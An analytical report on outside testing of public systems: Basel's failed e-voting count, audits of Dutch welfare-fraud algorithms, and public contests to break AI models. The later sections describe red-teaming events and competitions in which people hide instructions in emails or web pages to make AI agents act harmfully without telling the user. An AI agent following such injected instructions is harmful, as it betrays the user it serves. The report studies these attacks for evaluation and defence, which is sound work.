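On 8 March 2026, Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes in a national referendum. About 10,300 of its citizens living abroad and some 30 voters with disabilities were entitled to vote online, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The votes had arrived safely and remained encrypted on the server. The canton had stored a key for decrypting them on USB sticks, but none of the three sticks officials tried worked, even with the correct code.

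Santamarta (2026), in *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, compared the official statements with the published code to work out what had probably happened. When members of the canton's electoral board set up a vote, they each choose a password of at least 24 characters, which is too long to guess. The software combines these passwords into the secret key and then erases the passwords. The board has to supply them again for the count, so Basel's board had most likely saved them on the sticks. The design is a sensible way to stop anyone from reading votes early, but nobody can read the votes at all if the passwords are lost.

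Santamarta does not believe that three secure sticks could fail at once by accident. He suspects that someone repeatedly entered a wrong PIN until the sticks erased themselves, perhaps to discredit online voting, but he offers no direct evidence of tampering. If each stick had a 1% chance of failing independently, all three would fail together one time in a million, so a common cause is likely. That cause could be sabotage, but sticks that the same people bought, prepared and stored together could also share a manufacturing fault or a setup mistake. Basel-Stadt ordered an external investigation, and prosecutors opened a criminal one.

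None of the public tests in the table covered this failure. Testers attacked Swiss Post's copy of the system, and the sticks belonged to the canton. Staatskanzlei des Kantons Basel-Stadt's *E-Voting Basel-Stadt* (2025), published three months earlier, makes the canton's staff responsible for buying the computers and storing the hardware. Fontes's examination dealt with software development. Santamarta had won €15,000 in 2021 for showing that a USB stick could carry malware into the system, a problem Swiss Post had fixed, but his finding did not concern sticks that stop working.

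An inexpensive tabletop exercise, like those disaster agencies run, might have exposed the problem. Someone could have asked the electoral board to rehearse the count with every stick missing, and the board would then have had to say where its backup was. Each extra copy of a password gives a thief another chance to read or alter votes, so a canton has to weigh that risk against the risk of losing the votes altogether.

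### Critics' objections to internet voting

Opponents of electronic voting were making their case before the Basel failure. In January 2019, two months before the researchers reported the first flaw, a committee of politicians and computer experts presented plans for a campaign against electronic voting. The campaign sought a five-year moratorium and needed 100,000 signatures to force a national vote. When the committee announced the official launch in March, opponents argued that the flaw had permanently undermined trust. Officials drew the opposite conclusion, and the Chancellery's spokesman said the test had shown that publication was the right approach. Finding a serious flaw supports both positions to some extent, because it shows that the checking works and that a product its makers considered finished was not safe.

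The system's complexity is a stronger objection. Lewis and colleagues examined one isolated part of the code and warned that they could not rule out critical errors in the rest. Most voters cannot judge a zero-knowledge proof and have to trust the few people who can, whereas they can understand how officials count paper ballots, and party observers can watch the count. Santamarta replies that paper elections already rely on computers to collect and transmit results. That is true, but a canton that distrusts its computers can recount the paper by hand. Basel-Stadt could not do this for its 2,048 electronic votes, even though they were intact, because there were no paper ballots to count.

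The scale of a failure also matters. A member of the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, the cantonal parliament, asked the government whether the same breakdown would have been a catastrophe if all residents had been voting online. Federal rules limit this danger for now, because online voting remains a trial open to at most 30% of the voters in a canton and 10% nationally (Fichter 2026, *Die Post lagert Teile von eVoting an Swisscom aus*). The limits do not apply to citizens abroad or people with disabilities, for whom postal voting may be slow or difficult. Their realistic alternative to an imperfect online vote is sometimes no vote. This is the best argument for continuing the trials, but a much weaker one for extending them to people who live near a polling station.

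Five cantons offered online voting on 29 November 2026, and all five plan to expand their trials, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). Graubünden will open online voting to 48 of its 100 municipalities in February. Basel-Stadt's trials remain suspended. Its government accepted in March that the e-voting failure there had violated the political rights of a voter in France who had complained. She also wanted a ruling on whether officials had neglected their duty of care, but the Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible because the canton had already granted what she had asked for.

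The system that testers attacked in 2026 will also change at the beginning of 2028, when the telecommunications company Swisscom starts running the underlying servers, storage and networks. Swiss Post will keep the electronic ballot boxes and the other components needed for verification in its own data centre. Some people involved told Fichter that the outsourcing goes further, which Swiss Post denies. Swisscom's staff and equipment will create new attack paths that the earlier tests could not cover, so the system will need testing again before the cantons rely on it.

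## Outside audits of welfare fraud algorithms in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Welfare agencies that use software to look for fraud rarely show outsiders the source code, whereas Swiss Post has to publish the code of its voting system. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, contacted dozens of cities about their fraud detection systems, and only Rotterdam handed over enough to analyze how one worked. Amsterdam later disclosed a newer system that it was still developing. In both cities, outsiders looked at whether the system sent investigators to people who had done nothing wrong. GAO's covert tests of the US health insurance marketplace looked for the opposite fault, measuring how easily an ineligible person could get coverage.

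### How a fraud risk score is made

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and cannot regularly interview all of them to check that they are still entitled. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build to choose some of them for interviews. The model was trained on data about 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. Each person had a label showing whether investigators had found a violation, with no distinction between honest mistakes and deliberate cheating. The data also included 315 variables about each person, such as age, the length of their last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and what caseworkers thought of them.

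A program searched these records for patterns that separated the violators from the rest. It built 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones. The model scored each current recipient by combining the results of all 500 trees into a number between 0 and 1. The city then ranked everyone by score, treated the top tenth as high risk and selected about 1,000 people for investigation in an average year.

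Some investigations involved only a document check, but others were much more intrusive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article that Lighthouse Reports produced with WIRED, describes how investigators searched a mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes in her home and questioned her about her private life in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

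How a city chose which past cases to investigate can distort the risk scores. In an invented example, 20% of men and 20% of women on welfare break a rule. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It investigates 1,000 women because someone reported them, and since half of the reports are correct, it finds 500. In the training data, women seem two and a half times as likely as men to break the rules, so the model gives them higher scores. The city then investigates more women and uses the results to train the next year's model.

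Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, such as all the men in one postal area. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city had checked at random. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. If half of those 52 had broken a rule, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all young people who had done so would be about 36% to 64%, even if the city had chosen the 52 at random. Yet age influenced the algorithm's score more than any other variable, and being young raised it.

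### The local auditor's warning

In April 2021, Rotterdam's independent Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) reported in *Gekleurde technologie* that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and that nobody had overall responsibility for them. Recipients could not see how the fraud model had contributed to their selection. The auditor also warned that low literacy, one of the model's inputs, could act as a proxy for another variable and so lead to biased results. The city accepted all six of the auditor's recommendations.

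Days later, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, asked the city council to halt the profiling altogether until it was clear whether it could be lawful. The city had defended the model by saying it burdened fewer people. Internal documents give this defence some support, as they rated the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means its checks found violations one and a half times as often, 1,000 interviews would uncover about 315 violations, compared with 210 at random. Finding 315 at random would take 1,500 interviews and involve 500 more people who had done nothing wrong.

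The benefit may have been smaller than the favourable figures suggest. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at another of the city's performance measures, called the model "essentially random guessing". FNV and Platform Burgerrechten also replied that a city cannot make up for prejudice against one group by troubling everyone else less. Even on the favourable figures, 685 of the 1,000 interviews would be with people who had followed the rules, and the total does not show which groups they came from.

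Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, though its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, gives early 2022 as the end of use. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) places the end in 2023 and links it to the journalists' investigation. But the investigation appeared in March 2023, over a year after the model went out of use, so the auditor deserves more of the credit.

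### Changing one attribute at a time

The journalists spent almost two years obtaining the model and its code. For privacy reasons, Rotterdam refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the web code behind the charts accidentally contained the real records, without names. The journalists could then enter any profile into the model and see the score it received.

One of their published examples starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He is 16,815th on a list of 30,000, where higher numbers mean higher risk and everyone above 27,000 may face an investigation. The journalists changed his attributes step by step until he became "Sara", an invented single mother:

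| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

After three changes she is still 242 places below the line, and adding money trouble moves her above it. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, because the decision trees can use different factors for women than for men. The table therefore doesn't give a fixed penalty for having children or being poor.

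To measure the effect of gender across many people, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data. Everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and all other variables stayed the same. The model flagged about 9% of the men and 11.3% of the women as high risk, so a woman was 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as an otherwise identical man. Struggling with Dutch had a larger effect. When the journalists changed all the variables measuring Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

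The test changes only one attribute, so it gives strong evidence about what raises a score inside the model, but it can miss effects that work through other variables. In the original data, parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the whole, but giving everyone one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from circumstances that tend to accompany parenthood. The copies can also contain combinations that are very rare in reality, such as a person over 60 with a small child.

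The test is much weaker evidence that the model harmed people when the city used it. Rotterdam would not reveal which people in the data had broken a rule, so the journalists could not check whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. A high score also led only to an investigation, after which an official decided about the benefit. But an investigation can itself be harmful, as it was for the woman with the toothbrushes.

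Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the variables four times without removing the bias. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken* (2023), the city was selecting people at random by January 2023 and planned a new model that would learn only from random checks. This would have fixed the distortion caused by tips and campaigns. The city later dropped the new model because it could not rule out that variables such as language skills would lead to discrimination.

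The public record of the old model is still unreliable. The Algorithm Register lists it as using no information on age, which cannot be true of the version the journalists tested. The Court of Audit examined the city's algorithms again at the council's request, and its second report was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

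Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 to screen new welfare applications and pick out those that deserved an investigation. At the time, caseworkers did this by reading each application. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer applicants, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

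Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each variable affects the score, and they left out gender, nationality and eventually age. Because the model had no gender variable, changing one attribute, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, would have revealed nothing about gender bias. The other variables could still act as proxies for gender, so the only way to find such bias was to compare results for real men and women.

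The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, told the city to stop. It argued that using so much personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other variables but carried on.

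Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that officials could have examined the categories in Rotterdam's model and identified its bias before using it. The council's objection to age supports this, since its members spotted the problem from a list of variables alone. But they could not have learned from the list which groups the finished model would treat worse.

In May 2022 the city tested the first version of the model on past applications, and experts reviewed the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

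To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved an investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The difference between the two groups then almost disappeared in the city's tests.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of, say, migrant women in a particular district. Unequal treatment of such subgroups is hard to detect because each added trait makes the groups smaller. Five yes-or-no traits produce 32 combinations, so 1,600 applications would average 50 per combination.

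### How one fairness measure improves while another worsens

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, they work out roughly as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
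| Did not deserve an investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not deserve it | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

An innocent non-Dutch applicant was much more likely to face an investigation than an innocent Dutch one. But among the applicants the model flagged, Dutch people were more often innocent. Either finding could support a complaint of discrimination.

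The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, so that every group would carry the same burden. Suppose a correction cuts the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 and leaves the 353 correct flags unchanged. The share of all applicants wrongly flagged is then 13.7% in both groups. Among innocent people, the non-Dutch rate falls from 43.9% to 137/403 = 34%, which is closer to the Dutch figure. But the share of non-Dutch flags that are wrong falls to 137/490 = 28%, widening the gap between the groups on this measure from about 6 percentage points to almost 12. The city's real correction had the same kind of effect.

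Once the city's measure is equal, the rate among innocent people cannot be equal too, because

share of all applicants wrongly flagged = share who are innocent × rate of wrongful flags among the innocent.

In these figures, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were innocent. Because these shares differ, the last term must also differ between the groups if the left side is the same for both and is not zero.

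Two measures improve together in this example, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in suggesting that improving one measure always makes another worse. The arithmetic shows only that an imperfect model cannot satisfy all of them when the groups differ in how often they deserve an investigation. The 53% and 40% also depend on caseworkers' labels, which the city admitted were subjective.

Correcting for one group can also hurt another. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the difference grew after the correction for nationality.

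### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. The bias had also reversed: women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The model flagged too many people because its cut-off score was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Even if the model treated both groups the same,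 a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 196 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

According to the city's own, more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Any claim that the model beat the caseworkers is doubtful, because Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city had no human decisions from the same period to compare it with.

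Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. Its manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. City council members agreed with the decision to stop it in April 2024.

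Amsterdam chose to run these tests itself and acted on the results within months. This is some evidence against Van Loo's view that agencies need outside pressure to act on bad results. But the city had listed Smart Check in a public register, and de Zwart had just advised politicians to end it. Groot Wassink said other parties would have "rightly criticized" him for defending a biased algorithm, so publicity probably influenced the decision.

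### Repairing a system or stopping it

Stopping a system is a remedy that needs no retest, but the city still has to choose whom to investigate. Rotterdam's random selection gives everyone the same chance of being chosen, but it leads to more interviews with people who have done nothing wrong. In 2023, 89% of the city's checks found that the benefit was lawful, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024). Amsterdam went back to letting caseworkers choose, although its own test had found them to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

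Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human officials. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times. The criticism of the city's failure to deal with human bias is fair, but it is a weaker argument for Smart Check, since the pilot produced no good evidence that the model was less biased than the people it replaced.

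De Zwart would object even if the model had passed every test, because he doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the caseworkers' process was also discriminatory, and added that her group had always said so. Letting applicants challenge the software might not win their support. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

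Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that advises on such systems, takes a position between the two. It would allow profiling welfare recipients under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. According to Leiden University's *Algoprudence* (2023), Rotterdam's model prompted this advice, which the organisation presented to the Dutch digitalisation minister on 29 November 2023.

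Much of this disagreement depends on how an investigation affects an innocent person. An imperfect model that spares hundreds of people an interview may be worth having if the investigation is only a short conversation. But if strangers search people's laundry, the model's mistakes are hard to defend even if they are spread perfectly equally. Rotterdam has tried to make its checks less frightening by sending a plain-language leaflet with the invitation and letting people bring someone along, which helps people who were wrongly selected by any method.

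Outsiders have had less success with national agencies. The French welfare authority, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and in June 2025 campaigners were taking it to court over alleged discrimination against disabled people and people on low incomes. Sweden's social insurance agency refused to disclose its model's code, variables or recent fairness tests, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, although a supervisory authority supplied some data. Privacy law makes it hard to release individual records, so Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

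## Public contests to break AI models

Unlike most welfare agencies, some technology companies have invited the public to attack their AI systems and offered prizes for success. Early contests dealt with photographs and chatbots, while more recent ones target AI agents, which can use tools to send an email, edit code or buy something for a user. The contests have produced thousands of examples of failure, but there is little public evidence of what the companies fixed.

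### Twitter's image-cropping algorithm

Twitter used to crop photographs with an algorithm that predicted which part of a picture people would look at first. Users complained in October 2020 that it did not treat everyone equally, and the company's study confirmed this. In May 2021 Twitter began to show ordinary photographs uncropped on phones. It then held a contest for outsiders to find harms that its study had missed. The company gave entrants the model and its code, accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August, and appointed four judges (Twitter, 2021).

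According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the hardest part was writing a scoring system specific enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover many kinds of harm. Different harms earned different numbers of points, and the judges also considered how well entrants explained why their findings mattered.

The winner used a counterfactual method, the same general approach as the journalists' test in Rotterdam, and showed that the algorithm tended to favour slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. The runner-up found that the algorithm rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures. The third-place entry showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes.

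Twitter had started its main repair before the contest, so the entrants did not prompt it, but the company said it would use the scoring system in its own risk assessments. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures. Opening the algorithms that arrange users' timelines or choose their advertisements would have been a more serious test. The prizes were also small, totaling $7,000 for five winners according to Tech Brew (2021).

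### Chatbots at DEF CON

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter team behind the contest, helped to organise a much larger one in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House supported the event, and Mislove (2023), a White House official, described it in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* as the first public red-teaming event of its kind. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied language models.

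The organisers' statement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants over two and a half days, including 220 community college students. Each participant had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. One challenge was to get a chatbot to make a mathematical error, and another was to get it to describe an invented mountain range as real. Independent judges reviewed successful submissions and awarded points. The three top scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

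ITPro Today reported some of the results, which the organisers published the following April:

| Goal | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection for bias | 40% |
| Calling one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 20% |

These percentages do not mean that the chatbots got three-quarters of their sums wrong, because participants chose which conversations to submit. They held 17,469 conversations but made only 2,702 submissions, about one for every six or seven, and presumably submitted the ones they thought had worked. The ranking of the challenges is more informative, because participants had the same reason to be selective on every challenge. It suggests that the chatbots of 2023 were much better at refusing to say something hateful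 than at avoiding mistakes.

One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. Contestants did much better with questions that contained a false assumption, which a chatbot would often accept and expand on. Ordinary users can ask such questions by accident, so Chowdhury argued that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs.

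The published results don't show which company's model did worst. According to the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not label answers by company. The models were not equivalent either, since some were research versions with little safety training and others had extra layers of protection. The organisers offer the data to developers as a benchmark, but their summary lists no repairs that developers made.

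### Qualifying rounds and written standards

DEF CON's organisers changed the format the next year. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the second contest "less flashy and more procedural". Participants looked for major flaws in a model instead of individual inputs that produced a bad answer, with a grand prize for the best single submission.

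*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model for public exercises based on three that took place in late 2024. The American exercise began with an online qualifying round, run with the standards agency NIST and open to any US resident aged 18 or over. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make three systems misbehave as often as possible. They sought harmful food advice from a meal planner, wrong or nonsensical advice from a travel assistant, and spoilers from a system meant to discuss films without revealing their endings.

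The organisers chose a team from the 30 highest scorers for the next round, held at a security conference that October. Four owners of office software had applied to have it tested. The testers worked in two groups and looked for failures in six categories of risk from a NIST framework. They also had to judge whether the framework was useful for this kind of work.

A written standard makes results easier to compare, because two testers who disagree about whether an answer is harmful can at least consult the same definition. But it can also narrow what testers look for. An AI practitioner told Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, that people given a list of known problems tend to report examples from it, even if the organisers encourage them to look further. Asking the testers to criticise the framework is a sensible precaution against this.

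The qualifying round is harder to assess because it rewarded people for producing many failures in a few simple applications, which may not be the skill needed to find a subtle problem in office software. Kennedy and colleagues say the high scorers still came from many backgrounds and disciplines. Some organisers of the exercises co-wrote the paper, however, so its favourable assessment is not independent.

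A third exercise, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for harms specific to nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that Singapore's government is using the results to develop new tests. The exercise was a good use of public participation, because researchers at an English-speaking laboratory cannot easily tell what would be insulting in another language.

### Competitions to hijack AI agents

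The security company Gray Swan AI runs online competitions in which people try to make AI agents break their rules. Some attackers give the agent instructions directly. Others hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The institute sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 invented situations, and over 62,000 succeeded. Software judged the attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of misbehaviour the organisers tested.

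The 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts amount to a success rate of 3.4%. The paper's average is higher, at 12.7%, because it is calculated per user session instead of per attempt.

The choice of denominator also matters in the next competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues) reported the results in March 2026. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful, such as marking an important email as read, and gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

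Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to ask for a verdict. Dziemian and colleagues call each try a chat and each request for a verdict a submission. There were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so

successes per submission = 8,648 / 67,634 ≈ 12.8%

successes per chat = 8,648 / 271,588 ≈ 3.2%.

The 12.8% measures how often participants were right in thinking an attack was worth submitting. The 3.2%, the share of all attempts that were confirmed successes, is the better guide to how much effort an attacker needs. It may be slightly too low, because nobody judged the chats that participants did not submit, and some of those may have worked without their noticing.

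Dziemian and colleagues compare models by the rate of successful attacks per chat, which ranges from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the organisers hid the models' names and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. But the rates are for models without the filters that companies often add, and the organisers asked some companies to switch theirs off. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date.

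Even the lowest rate gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after a hundred attempts and over 99% after a thousand.

The attempts differed by scenario, though. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and never succeeded in the other 24. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle its email may care more about those 13 scenarios than about the overall success rate of 0.5%. The other 24 are not necessarily safe either. If attackers spread their 12,000 or so chats with this model evenly, each scenario received about 324. For a scenario with no successes, the rule of three then puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3/324, or about 0.9%, which is higher than the model's overall rate.

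The paper describes its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better. The rates also don't measure how often such attacks happen in ordinary use.

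### What the prizes reward

The 2025 competition's prize pool of $171,800 came to about $2.80 per successful attack, and the 2026 competition's $40,000 came to about $4.60. Swiss Post, by contrast, has paid €40,000 for a single flaw in its voting system. Competitions are therefore a cheap way to collect many examples, but there may be fewer distinct weaknesses than examples.

In the 2026 data, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The organisers had removed exact copies but not close variations, so all 63 counted as successes, though for a developer they may amount to one problem. Prizes for the largest number of successes encourage this repetition. Singh and colleagues report that some of the people Anthropic paid to attack its models also filled in a template over and over to finish more tasks.

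The 2025 organisers reduced this problem by also offering prizes for speed and for being the first to succeed. They could also pay more for attacks on the most resistant models. When Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the target. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A successful attack on a strong model therefore tends to reveal a weakness that many models share, and counting all successes equally undervalues it.

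### Whether lay participants find different harms

Organisers of public contests argue that people from different backgrounds notice different problems. Austin Carson, who helped organise the 2023 event, told Michigan Public that everyone has their own way of speaking and thinking. This matters because people attack chatbots with ordinary language.

Twitter's contest gives this argument some support. Several entrants found harms to groups that the company's study had not considered, including veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities. Some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. But universities and companies also entered, so a second group of experts might have found the same things. Twitter had also asked entrants to go beyond its study, which gave them a reason to look for other harms.

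At DEF CON, a student asked a chatbot about her small home town in India and received only a general answer. Few professional testers would have thought of that town or recognised that the answer was empty. Her example is persuasive evidence that public contests can find failures that testers need to know a place or community to notice, but it is little evidence about other failures, such as an agent leaking a password.

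Experts seem to have the advantage when the goal is to win points. The DEF CON winner was a Stanford computer science student who specialised in AI, and the runner-up credited existing knowledge of AI models. In the 2026 competition, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, much as a few specialists made most of the important discoveries in the Swiss voting system. An AI governance expert complained to Singh and colleagues that developers treat testing as something that "people you pick off the street" can do without training.

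Contests benefit from people who know how to attack models and from people, such as students, who bring knowledge the attackers lack, but a single leaderboard is a poor way to judge both. Giving one point for each success will favour the skilled attackers. Twitter's judges handled this better by giving credit for explaining who would suffer and why.

### Publicity and repairs

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events, including the one at DEF CON. One student there saw some value in the contest but suspected that companies were using it to look good while "they're just harvesting data". A security practitioner called red-teaming in general something of a waste of time when developers have no process for acting on the results. According to the report, companies rarely told the consultants who tested their models what they had changed.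 Winners of public contests are therefore unlikely to find out either.

One of the two organisations behind the report by Singh and colleagues, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, had helped to host the DEF CON event, so the report is not the work of hostile outsiders.

The organisers reply that private testing is worse, because a company's own staff then decide what counts as a failure and whether the model passes. Chowdhury told ITPro Today that public exercises bring in a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team has. The events also teach people to be sceptical. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that participants who discover they can make a chatbot say anything may conclude that they shouldn't trust it.

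This is a good defence of inviting the public, but it doesn't address the complaint about repairs, because someone can learn a great deal in 50 minutes at DEF CON even if no company reads the transcript.

Gray Swan has a clearer process for passing attacks to developers. It gives each participating company the attacks on that company's own models, and gives the full data to the British and American governments' AI institutes. It published only 95 attacks, which worked on a Qwen model but not on any of the closed commercial models. This resembles coordinated disclosure in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the maker before telling the public. But a developer that receives the data does not have to fix anything or report what it did.

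Dziemian and colleagues found one sign of improvement. When they ran their collection of successful attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model that had not been in the contest, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favors the newer model, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against the older one. The paper also gives no evidence that Google used the contest's data to improve the model.

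Checking a repair is difficult even for the company, because language models do not always respond to the same input in the same way. If an attack works half the time and the company retries it once without changing anything, there is a 50% chance that the attack will fail and the flaw will appear fixed. Without a repair, five attempts in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time (0.5^5), so a retest needs several attempts.

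Organisers could require each company that enters to publish later how many of the reported weaknesses it tried to fix and how many attacks still work. Publishing these numbers would not help criminals, and it would let participants see whether their work had made a difference. Companies might refuse to take part on those terms, since these contests are voluntary.

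## Outside evaluators of frontier AI companies

Public contests let thousands of strangers attack an AI model, but developers give their closest access to a few organisations they choose themselves. These organisations test frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, often before release. They have found many serious problems, but there is little public evidence of what developers did about them. In 2026, some of the tests got out of control and affected real people and companies.

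### Who tests, who pays and who publishes

Governments run some of the evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which sponsored one of Gray Swan's competitions, tests models for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Non-profit evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what models can do without human help, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Specialist firms such as Irregular build simulated computer networks for models to attack. Developers also invite individual experts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a network of outside red-teamers whom OpenAI asks to look for unfamiliar risks.

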